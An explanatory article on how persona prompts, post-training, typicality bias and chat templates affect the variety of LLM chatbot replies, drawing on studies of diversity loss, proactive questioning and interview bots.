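# Instruction-following and loss of variety in LLM conversation: what persona prompts and examples can and cannot do

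## The claim and the kind of chatbot it describes

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation, usually in text. Most chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use chatbots to answer customers, tutor pupils, play characters and keep people company. In role-play and companionship, the program has to do more than answer correctly. It has to talk somewhat as a person would, and that includes proactivity, which means sometimes raising a topic, view, need or question without being asked.

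Developers mostly pursue this by writing instructions. They describe a character and how it talks, add a few sample replies and leave the rest to the model. In March 2025, three researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba argued in *Towards Anthropomorphic Conversational AI* (Wei, Li and Ding, 2025) that the more strongly a model follows its instructions, the less dynamic its replies become. If they are right, the improvements in instruction-following that make models dependable at office work also make them duller to talk to.

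### One prompt, one call

The developer's standing text is called the system prompt. In a conversational product, it usually opens with a persona prompt, which describes the character the model should play and how that character talks, such as "You are Dana, 31, you work in a garden centre, you are dry but kind." Style rules follow, such as "write short messages" or "take the initiative". In-context examples come next. These are sample phrases or exchanges for the model to imitate without any retraining. The developer's program adds the dialogue so far and sends everything to the model in a single request, or call, and the model returns one reply. When the user answers, the program adds the new messages to the history and sends everything again, including the system prompt.

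*Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (2023) describes the scheme as a model generating a response r, given a task background D and a conversation history C. Each reply is a draw from a distribution p(r | D, C). D stays the same throughout the conversation, while C grows with each turn.

Commercial services still work this way. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, requests are stateless by default, so the program has to send the full conversation each time. A newer option, still in beta, stores the history on Anthropic's servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The developer can also write earlier assistant messages by hand, and the model receives these as its own past replies even though it never produced them. On recent models, the developer can also add a system instruction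 partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the top, although in the basic design the standing prompt stays the same throughout.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply, within a single call. On Claude Opus 5.5, developers cannot switch this off, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. The model can use this reasoning to work out what a moment in the conversation calls for.

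### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates that a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling routine picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next token. A fifty-word reply takes roughly eighty steps.

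A setting called temperature controls how far the routine favours the likeliest tokens. If p_i is the model's probability for token i, the routine samples at temperature T from

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

which means: raise each probability to the power 1/T, then rescale so that they add up to one. Suppose a user has just come back from a swim and says so, and the model gives "Where" a 60 per cent chance of opening the reply, "I" 30 per cent and "My" 10 per cent. At temperature 1 those figures stand. At 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent; at 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19. As T approaches zero the routine picks "Where" every time. The choice matters beyond one word, because a reply that opens with "Where" will almost certainly be a question, and a reply that opens with "I" will probably be a remark.

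Lowering the temperature is one way to sharpen a probability distribution, which means making likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Training can also sharpen the distribution, in which case the model's own probabilities are already concentrated on fewer outputs before sampling starts.

Wei and colleagues worked with Qwen-max, one of Alibaba's own models. According to the January 2026 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen API reference*, the service by default chooses among the 20 most likely tokens and applies a "presence penalty" of 1.5, which lowers the probability of any token that already occurs in the text. So at least in that later version, the service does not always choose the most likely token, and it discourages repeated wording. But the penalty applies to tokens, and "Where's the lake?" and "Do you go often?" make the same conversational move while sharing only the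 question mark.

Developers also can't always use these controls. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests that set the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model Anthropic released in October 2026. A developer who wants livelier conversation from such a model has to change the prompt or the program around the model.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model, a language model that can only predict text. If given a question, a base model may well continue with three more questions, as in a school worksheet. Anthropic describes such models as "not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions". Developers turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and then on preferences or rewards. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from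 human feedback, people rank two or more candidate texts, and training makes outputs that resemble the higher-ranked ones more likely.

After post-training, the model still predicts tokens, and it has no separate component that checks each reply against the rules. An instruction is more text in D, which shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. For example, after "keep your messages short", the marker that ends a reply becomes likely sooner. Instruction-following here means how reliably the model's output satisfies the requests in its prompt.

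That definition allows two rather different tests, and *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of long conversations in which models play characters, uses both. It uses one set of prompts to test the broad quality of responses to requests, and a benchmark called IFBench to test how precisely models follow stated constraints. A model can follow constraints precisely and still miss what the person wanted. There is no agreed test for an instruction like "take the initiative", and a bot that ends every message with a question arguably passes a literal test of it while failing the broader one. Much of the dispute over the Alibaba claim depends on which test people mean when they call a model good at following instructions.

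### What Wei, Li and Ding assert

Wei and colleagues start from the one-call design and give two examples. A model told to be proactive keeps asking the user questions, and one told to be concise becomes curt. In both cases the model follows the prompt, but the conversation gets worse as a result.

An invented exchange shows how this feels to the user. Dana, the garden-centre character, has been told to be friendly and take the initiative. The user mentions just getting back from a swim, and Dana replies, "Lovely! Where do you swim?" The user writes, "The lake behind the station. It was freezing." Dana replies, "Brr! Do you go there often?" The user writes, "Most mornings, since the divorce really." Dana replies, "What a great habit! What do you enjoy most about it?" The user writes, "The quiet, I suppose." Dana replies, "I love that! Any plans for the rest of the day?"

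Each of Dana's messages is friendly, relevant and hard to fault on its own, but together they read like a questionnaire. A friend might have admitted to hating cold water, or accepted the remark about the quiet without asking about it, and would probably have noticed the divorce. If the developer now adds "keep it brief", Dana may stop asking questions, but could answer the message about the divorce with "Makes sense" and the one about the quiet with "Nice".

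The cause Wei and colleagues give is that the model picks the most probable next word. This explanation is incomplete, because chatbots usually sample and because post-training has already changed which words are probable. Still, a preference for likely words could hurt a conversation more than a single answer. If a model opens each reply with a question 60 per cent of the time, and each reply is an independent draw, all four replies will open with a question in about 13 per cent of four-reply conversations. If the model opens with a question 78 per cent of the time, that figure rises to about 37 per cent, and at 95 per cent it reaches 81 per cent. Real replies are not independent, since each depends on the conversation so far, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

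The authors describe a dilemma in trying to fix this with a better prompt. If the request is vague, the model misinterprets it, treating "be proactive" as "ask questions". If the developer spells out what proactive means, the prompt fills up with rules, or the behaviour becomes mechanical. Dana's developer, for example, might add that she should ask at most one question in three messages, share an opinion sometimes, and never question a user who seems upset. Each rule fixes a fault that someone has noticed, but others remain undiscovered, and a model that follows the rules to the letter may ask its question on every third message. The authors also found that the model tends to repeat any sample replies it is given.

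All of this comes from the authors' experience building such systems, and they do not measure it. Their experiment tests their proposed remedy, a framework of several model calls, but not the claim about instruction-following. A simple test would run one model with and without the request for initiative and count what changes from turn to turn. This would show whether the instruction does harm, but not whether it does more harm in models that follow instructions better. Testing that would require giving the same prompt to models that differ in instruction-following and checking whether the better followers vary their conversation less. Such models also differ in size, age and training, so those differences could also explain the result.

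The complaint did not end with the models of early 2025. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (July 2026) again finds that a polite and complete answer does not amount to behaving "like a plausible person in a private chat". It reports that in longer conversations, models often repeat questions, forget established facts, shift persona or end the exchange for no natural reason. These faults are of some help in judging the Alibaba claim because they are of different kinds. Repeated questions show too little variation, while a character who changes halfway through varies too much, or in the wrong respect. A developer who wants "more dynamic" dialogue therefore has to decide what should vary and what should stay the same.

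### Three kinds of variety

Researchers use "diversity" for several quantities, and evidence about one is often used in arguments about another. The notation from the one-call design helps separate these quantities.

Variety across answers is the spread of replies when D and C stay fixed and the model answers the same message many times. You can see it only by comparing many users' answers, because each user gets just one. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) examines this kind of variety by breaking supportive replies down into tactics such as validation, advice and paraphrase. Three models used the tactics in nearly the same order of frequency as people did, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, but with far less diversity. Sharpening would produce this pattern, because it keeps the ranking of options and makes the rare ones rarer, but other processes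 could too. Self-disclosure appeared in 17.2 per cent of human replies and in none of the models'. Developers may have chosen this deliberately, since a chatbot that reports personal experiences could seem deceptive.

Variety across characters is the difference between replies when D changes: whether a retired sea captain, a nervous student and Dana sound like three people or like one assistant. In the study of templatic responses, the pattern of tactics differed a good deal between the first sample of people and a second sample, drawn from Reddit users (the correlation was only 0.37), while two samples of models gave much the same results. Who was speaking therefore made a large difference among people. But the study compared different models, not one model in different roles, so it leaves open how far a persona prompt can produce that difference.

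Variety across turns is the change from one reply to the next within a single conversation, as C grows and D stays fixed. Dana lacks this kind of variety, and both of the Alibaba illustrations concern it. A bot can have variety across answers without variety across turns, and vice versa. For example, a higher temperature might give each of a thousand users a different opening question and still leave them all with a bot that only asks questions. A bot could also tell every user the same story in its third message without repeating itself within any conversation.

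The best measure of variety across turns comes from Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues' *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026). They trained classifiers to label each sentence of a supportive reply with one or more of ten tactics, and computed what they call stickiness, the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the same speaker's next turn. Stickiness was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The model figures come from 322 emotional-support conversations and the human figure from 50.

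Part of such a gap could be trivial, because a tactic that occurs in most turns will often occur in two turns running. Zhan and colleagues therefore also computed how often a tactic appears when the previous turn did not contain it. The previous turn made a large difference for the models but little for people. Some standard tools don't detect this repetition. BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, gave consecutive turns about the same similarity score for people (0.865) and for models (0.858 to 0.860), presumably because both stay on the subject. Users may still notice the repetition, since higher stickiness was modestly correlated with less willingness to talk to the system again (−0.287).

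These results call for caution because all three models are several generations old, and the human conversations came from a separate collection, with different people seeking support. The results also don't fit the Alibaba illustration well. By default, these models did repeat themselves, but they overused advice, which appeared in 64 to 89 per cent of their turns. Questions appeared in only 25 to 34 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the human supporters. If a companion chatbot asks its user too many questions, the cause is probably something other than its defaults, and the request for initiative in its prompt is the most obvious candidate.

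## How post-training narrows what a model says

Wei and colleagues attribute repetition to models predicting the most probable next word. If prediction were enough to cause this, base models, which only predict text, should be at least as repetitive as the assistants built from them.

Pretraining raises the probability of whatever came next in the training text, and over many texts a model does best by matching how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 60 per cent of people end their reply to a certain kind of message with a question. A model that gave a question a probability of 100 per cent would do terribly on the other 40 per cent of replies, so a well-trained base model ends up near 60 per cent. Sampling from it at temperature 1 produces a question about six times in ten. Getting a question every time would require taking the most likely option at every step or changing the probabilities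 first.

### Base models against assistants

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many options a model has as it writes. If H is the entropy of a whole reply (a standard measure of unpredictability) and N is its length in tokens, their "branching factor" is

exp(H / N)

A model that chose evenly among six tokens at every step would score 6, and one that always wrote the same reply would score 1. The researchers sampled 50 outputs per prompt from base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They used temperature 1 and excluded only the least likely tokens.

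The tuned models' branching factor was two to five times lower. At the start of a reply the gap could reach a factor of ten, such as 12 against 1.2. Those first tokens often determine whether a reply will be a question, a remark or a piece of advice, so a model with 1.2 options there has little room to vary the kind of reply it gives. The tasks were exam questions, news items, stories and similar text rather than chat, so the exact ratios may not carry over to conversation.

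With so few options left, changing the temperature has less effect on a tuned model. When Yang and colleagues moved from cautious sampling to the loosest setting on science and mathematics questions, the base version of Llama 3 70B lost 18.6 per cent of its score and the tuned version lost only 3.3 per cent. The contrast was weaker in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the base version lost 31 per cent and the tuned version 20 per cent.

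Some of the narrowing comes from prediction itself. In base models too, the branching factor usually falls as the text gets longer, even when the prompt is random characters. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model went on writing. A model that continues its own text therefore tends to become more predictable with or without post-training, but post-training makes it predictable from the first word.

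Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning does this largely by steering the model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model's predictions are narrow. They tested this by having a base model generate text while a small tuned model supplied a single word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words fell early in the reply, and the branching factor dropped. If they are right, much of the variety is still in the model, but it follows openings that the model now rarely uses.

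### Which stage loses the variety

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. A final stage of reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the model's own outputs, often based on automatic checks such as whether a sum is right.

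Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured the diversity of Tulu 3 70B's poetry at each of these stages, scoring how much poems written for the same prompt differed in meaning. The score fell from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO. But the relative effect of SFT and DPO varies between models. In the OLMo 2 family, Yang and colleagues found that SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model, while in the 13-billion-parameter model SFT cut it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent.

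Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family whose makers publish the model after every stage of training, on 15 tasks, from summaries and code to stories and contested moral questions. For each prompt, they drew 16 outputs at temperature 0.6 and measured the average distance in meaning between them. The versions all come from one base model, through three lines of training. The "Think" line was trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, and the "Instruct" line on a broader mix of sources. The "RL-Zero" line went straight from the base model to RL, without example answers or preference pairs.

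| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

*Changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks, as Karouzos and colleagues report them.*

Think and Instruct went through the same training stages in the same order and ended with about the same diversity, but they lost it at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Two related teachers write much alike, so a model that imitates them learns a narrow range of responses, which leaves little diversity for DPO to remove. Their Instruct results support this. Instruct's SFT stage started from the already narrowed Think model, and training on the broader mix restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. *Fine-Tuning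 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that SFT can reduce or increase diversity, depending on the model and the data. A tuned model can even be more varied than the text it should match.

The outputs lose variety mostly in meaning. On story prompts, the diversity of Think's wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling much the same story in different words. A penalty on repeated tokens, like the one in Alibaba's default settings, therefore acts on wording, which needs the least correction.

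The reasoning that many models now write before they answer does not cause the loss of variety either. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off reasoning in the Think models, the answers became less accurate but no more diverse. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied stories by 20 models and found that reasoning left each model's favourite names unchanged. Without countermeasures, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3 per cent of the time. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one such habit, writing stories about an Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data.

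### What reward training aims for

Narrow examples explain a loss of variety at SFT. A mathematical account of the loss at the preference stage also shows how an instruction could make a model repetitive. From here on, x stands for the model's full input, meaning the system prompt and conversation, and y for a possible reply. The letters D and r no longer have their earlier meanings.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model on people's choices between replies. It gives each reply a score r(x, y). They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well, but with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The training seeks the distribution p that makes the following as large as possible:

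average of r(x, y) − b × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of reply y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ p_ref), is the average of log[p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] over replies drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The number b sets how much drifting costs. The best possible p is

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / b) / Z(x)

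where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, use this equation to replace r in the objective, which then becomes b log Z(x) − b × KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is at its best, zero, only when p equals p*. DPO does without a separate reward model but aims at the same optimum.

For any two replies, Z(x) cancels:

p*(y₁|x) / p*(y₂|x) = [p_ref(y₁|x) / p_ref(y₂|x)] × exp((r₁ − r₂) / b)

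GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) draw two consequences from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. First, a modest difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With b = 0.1, if one reply scores half a point higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 150. Second, if two replies score the same, training doesn't change their relative probabilities, however small b is.

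Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this result. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse (the concentration of outputs on a few typical answers), because every reply that is possible under the reference model remains possible. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective produces collapse by design. A reply whose probability has dropped to one in a million is still possible, but no user is likely to see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the causes more clearly. It argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to concentrate, while the penalty only resists it.

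### Typicality bias

In conversation, several replies are often equally good. After "I just got back from a swim", asking about the lake may be as good as admitting that you hate cold water. According to the ratio above, reward training should not change the relative probabilities of two equally good replies, so something else is needed to explain why the model's choice among them narrows.

Zhang and colleagues propose typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar-sounding text when quality is equal. They point to psychological findings that people like what they have met before and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. As a stand-in for familiarity they use the log-probability that a base model gives the text, and they write the reward as

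r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + a log p_ref(y|x) + e(x)

where r_true is the reply's real quality, a is the weight that raters give to typicality, and e(x) is noise that is the same for every reply to a given prompt and so cancels out. Put this into the optimum, and the typicality term becomes exp((a/b) log p_ref), which is p_ref raised to the power a/b. It multiplies the p_ref already there:

p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x)^g × exp(r_true(x, y) / b), with g = 1 + a/b

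Among replies of equal quality, the last factor is constant, so the probabilities are proportional to p_ref^g. If a > 0, then g > 1 and the distribution sharpens. This has the same form as the temperature formula, with a temperature of 1/g, except that it acts on whole replies and training has built it into the model.

To estimate a, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful, and the estimate of a was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

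The estimate of 0.57 has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula for g, because it is based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of N tokens, the matching weight is a/N. With b = 0.1, for example, g is about 1.6 for a ten-token message and 1.07 for an eighty-token one, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. The data are therefore good evidence that a is positive, but much weaker evidence that the sharpening is strong.

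Two equally correct answers may also differ in quality, since the more familiar phrasing may be clearer. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the one to which a base model gave the higher probability in roughly 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, but the researchers could not hold correctness constant in these datasets, and GPT-4 made the judgments in one of them. Where the bias is real, collecting more ratings won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce the raters' preference for conventional answers. The remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, a prompt that asks for several replies with their probabilities, does not change the training.

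### From one question to ten in a row

An invented example shows what sharpening could do to a conversation. Suppose that at every turn the model playing Dana has two equally good replies, one ending in a question, with probability 0.60 in the reference model, and one ending in a remark, with probability 0.40. Let g be 5, a strong value chosen for illustration. The question's new probability is

0.60⁵ / (0.60⁵ + 0.40⁵) ≈ 0.88

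If turns are independent, the chance that ten replies in a row end in a question rises from 0.6 per cent to 29 per cent.

The example also assumes that there are only two possible replies. Suppose instead that the 0.60 covers six questions at 0.10 each, and the 0.40 covers two remarks at 0.20 each. With g = 5, the share of questions falls from 60 per cent to about 9 per cent, because each remark is likelier than any single question. Sharpening favours the likeliest individual reply, even when another kind of reply is likelier overall. Typicality bias can therefore make Dana more predictable without making her ask more questions. That fits the support conversations that Zhan and colleagues analysed, in which models that were not asked to take initiative repeated advice and asked fewer questions than people did.

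An instruction enters the calculation as a bonus. Suppose graders, whether people or programs, add a bonus D whenever a reply visibly obeys "be proactive", and that asking a question is the easiest way to obey visibly. With typicality left out (g = 1), the bonus multiplies the odds of a question by exp(D/b). The odds start at 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. They rise to about 4.1 when D/b = 1, a probability of 0.80, and to about 11 when D/b = 2, a probability of 0.92. The chance of ten questions in a row becomes 11 per cent in the first case and 42 per cent in the second.

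This time the number of different questions doesn't matter, because each gets the same bonus. The balance among them also stays the same. Dana would almost always ask questions, with as wide a range as before.

Stronger instruction-following could reduce variety if it means a larger D relative to b and if graders award the bonus one reply at a time. A model that follows instructions better would then repeat the rewarded move more often. Either condition can fail. A grader who reads the whole conversation might give the fourth question in a row no bonus, or mark it down, and a model trained on those judgments would learn when to stop asking. It would also be following the instruction better, in the broader sense of doing what the developer wanted.

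Karouzos and colleagues found that, among their RL-Zero models, the one trained only on rewards for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while the one trained on code kept 88 per cent. This is consistent with the formula, because those rewards check constraints on a reply's form. Many different replies can satisfy such a constraint, and they all receive the same bonus, so their relative probabilities don't change. Variety suffers when the constraint is itself a conversational move, such as taking the initiative, but none of the 15 tasks included a standing request to do that.

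The result is limited evidence. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and Olmo 3's RL stage has no penalty for drifting, which in theory should make concentration worse. The RL-Zero models probably kept their variety partly because training had not changed them much. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think, and scored 49 per cent on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, compared with 79 per cent for Think.

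### The chat template

Before a tuned model receives a conversation, the program wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where the system prompt, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They gave five tuned models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters the same requests with the full template and as a bare instruction. For six tasks, such as completing a story or answering an everyday question, they generated ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. For three more, such as writing a news item on a random topic, they generated 1,024 responses and measured how evenly the topics, places or titles were spread.

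The instruction without the template gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, Llama 3 8B scored 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.18 and 0.37. The exceptions included Qwen's news items and book recommendations.

To find out which part of the template matters, the researchers removed it in steps on three models and three tasks. They first replaced the real markers with meaningless ones in the same layout, then used only the plain words "user" and "assistant", and finally sent the instruction alone. The intermediate versions raised diversity only a little, and even the two plain words kept it well below that of the bare instruction. The models therefore seem to respond to the general look of an assistant dialogue and not just to particular markers. Across responses to 128 instructions, entropy over the first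 50 tokens was also consistently lower with the template, which agrees with the low branching factor that Yang and colleagues found at the start of tuned models' replies.

Higher temperatures increased diversity in both conditions, but much less with the template. Asking for creativity had uneven effects. With the template, a request for diversity raised the score on the same short stories only from 0.20 to 0.23, while the bare instruction scored 0.38. The same request with the template did better than the bare instruction on travel recommendations, but on book recommendations it cut the spread of titles by more than half.

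A developer can't simply drop the template, because commercial services apply it automatically and a chatbot needs some way to tell the model who said what. A model trained with the usual template can also perform worse without one. When Yun and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its IFEval score fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and its answers to general questions got worse.

Two other versions of the same small model do not fit the trade-off between instruction-following and variety that Wei and colleagues describe, although the results so far do. One learned from the same examples written as plain instructions, with no chat markers in training or in use. It scored 0.31 on IFEval, the same as the templated model, and was more diverse on eight of the nine tasks. The other used a mixture of chat templates. It scored much higher on IFEval, at 0.53, but was about as diverse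 as the templated model on the story tasks. In these models, how the researchers formatted the text affected instruction-following and variety separately. However, each response was a single turn, and a 3-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

### Counting only the good replies

A model may also score high on diversity because many of its outputs are bad. A base model asked for a story might instead write a list of writing tips or more prompts, and a measure of distance in meaning would count these as variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose "effective semantic diversity", which counts only outputs that are both acceptable and different. In its simplest form, it is the number of distinct, valid outputs divided by the number of attempts. For example, a base model that produces four valid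 outputs in 32 attempts, all different, scores 4/32, while a tuned model that produces 24 valid outputs in 32 attempts, only 12 of them distinct, scores 12/32.

They tested this on Llama models and versions tuned from them, using 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts, with 32 attempts at each. They ran the programs, counting a program as valid if it produced no errors and two programs as different if they gave different results. Another language model judged the stories' quality and similarity.

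When quality was ignored, the preference-tuned models were far less diverse than the base models, as in the other studies. But on effective diversity, which takes quality into account, they scored higher than both the base models and the models trained with SFT alone. This held for both code and stories, and most of the differences were large. Someone who wants twenty usable story ideas is therefore better off with the preference-tuned model.

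Someone talking to Dana, by contrast, gets one reply per turn. Nearly all of a modern model's replies are acceptable, so how much the acceptable ones differ matters most. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. The preference-tuned models scored higher overall because more of their programs worked.

Karouzos and colleagues made the same separation on six tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the lost diversity remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so nearly all of that loss came from removing mistakes. The figure was 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics problems and 83 per cent on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Casual conversation has no answer key, but it resembles IFEval more than programming because many different replies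 would be acceptable. The results for stories are consistent with this. Judges preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, although their diversity of meaning had fallen by 63 per cent.

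## Standing requests for initiative and for brevity

If training rewards visible compliance, as in the calculation with the bonus, the wording of a request determines which move a model repeats. This is a problem for "be proactive" and "be concise", Wei and colleagues' two examples, because developers write these requests once but want them to apply only some of the time.

The request is part of D in the notation of the one-call design, so it shifts the probabilities for the tenth reply just as it does for the first. A shop assistant who is told once to "chat to the customers a bit more" spreads the extra chat over the day, whereas a model receives the request again before every reply. The conversation so far, C, shows how many questions the earlier replies contain, but D doesn't specify how many would be enough.

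A request to "be proactive" doesn't specify how often or when to take the initiative. Dana's developer may imagine her taking it in about three replies out of ten, mostly when the conversation slows. But if the prompt includes only that request, taking the initiative is a reasonable choice in the first reply and, for the same reason, in each of the other nine.

The request also doesn't define initiative. The easiest way to show initiative is to ask a question, since a question takes one sentence, fits after almost any message and needs no facts about the character. An opinion or a story needs material that the prompt may not contain. For "be concise", the visible sign of compliance is a short reply, even if it omits something important.

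*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that models follow some habits of style much more readily than others when they rewrite users' messages in the voices of invented people. The rewrites almost always followed a person's emoji habits, but followed habits of punctuation and capitalisation only moderately. Messages grew longer for people who write at length but barely shrank for people who write briefly, no doubt partly because the rewriter had to keep the whole request.

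To make each person's quirks appear only occasionally, the researchers also applied them with a probability of 0.25 per message. That alone had no consistent effect on exaggerated style. An explicit cap in the prompt of two markers per message, counting things like greetings, slang and emoji, reduced it, possibly because a model can keep to a cap within a single message, whereas a rate of one in four applies across many messages.

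When a chatbot with a standing request annoys its users, the model may be following the request to excess or failing to follow it, or the request may be too vague to define what following it means. Adding the missing rate or limit helps distinguish these cases. If the behaviour improves, the request was too vague, and if the model ignores the limit, it follows instructions poorly. A model is too obedient in the strict sense if it does more than even a clear request calls for. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contains a possible example, in which models had to ask for facts missing from logic problems. When the researchers prevented models from answering before they had asked a minimum number of questions, the conversations grew by more than that minimum required.

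### Interviewers that rarely probe

An interviewing chatbot shows how a model responds to a standing request to ask questions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, built one from a 2025 preview of an OpenAI speech model, a short prompt and an outline of topics. The prompt included "Ask one question at a time and build on the participant's responses." Fifteen university students each talked to it for about 15 to 30 minutes about their use of AI tools, and two researchers labelled all 428 of its turns.

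Of these turns, 230 contained a question, and 66 of those (28.7 per cent) contained two or more, against the bot's instruction. Participants often answered only the first question. Another 116 turns only acknowledged what the participant had said. Only 21 turns (4.9 per cent of the total) were deepening probes, which ask for an example or more detail about the previous answer.

The probe figure is a lower bound because the researchers gave each turn one label and counted a turn with several questions as "stacked" even if one of them was a probe. They take the figure as evidence that probes are scarce, not as a precise proportion, and describe their figures as a snapshot of one model version. They also had no human interviewer doing the same job for comparison.

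Stacked questions were a clear failure to follow instructions. The rule was explicit and needed little judgment, yet the bot broke it in more than a quarter of the turns where it applied. A model that followed instructions better would have interviewed better in this respect. The shortage of probes seems to come more from a vague request. The outline listed topics to cover, but "build on the participant's responses" didn't specify how far to probe, so a bot could say "That's interesting" and move to the next topic without clearly disobeying.

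Some developers enforce the limit outside the prompt. In the interview chatbot described in *Disclose with Care* (2026), a separate component checks that each follow-up message contains exactly one question and can trigger a new message if it doesn't.

Even a bot that keeps to one question needs a criterion for stopping. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) tested a chatbot with no set end point. Participants could end the conversation when they liked, but several found that the questions became repetitive and returned to points they had already covered. The researchers think clearer instructions might help, and suggest that a separate program could check whether an answer is good enough to move on.

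The kind of question matters as well. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examined questions that models put to users in existing collections of conversations, and found that many served a task or kept the exchange going without showing curiosity. Questions seeking missing information were among the most common, while questions inviting reflection or another person's perspective were consistently rarer. "Do you go there often?" is one of the common kind. In the interviews, participants took it as a sign of listening when the bot paraphrased something they had said, which it did in 7 per cent of its turns. A remark that picked up on the quiet of the lake might therefore do more for Dana than another question.

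### An instruction that outlives its purpose

Developers sometimes want a chatbot to find out one particular thing about a user. In *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics*, Sato, Baba and colleagues (2025) had models chat casually about a topic such as fishing while trying to learn the answer to an unrelated question, such as whether the user is particular about audio equipment. The model had eight turns to get the answer without saying anything that would seem abrupt in the conversation.

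Crowdworkers played users with invented preferences. Three models led 50 chats each, and people led another 50 under the same instructions. Separate groups of three evaluators judged whether a chat revealed the answer and whether each utterance seemed abrupt.

| Result of the chat | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer obtained | 88% | 82% | 92% | 84% |
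| No abrupt utterance | 20% | 22% | 6% | 8% |
| Both | 12% | 12% | 2% | 0% |

*Each column gives shares of the 50 chats led by people or by the named model, from Sato and colleagues.*

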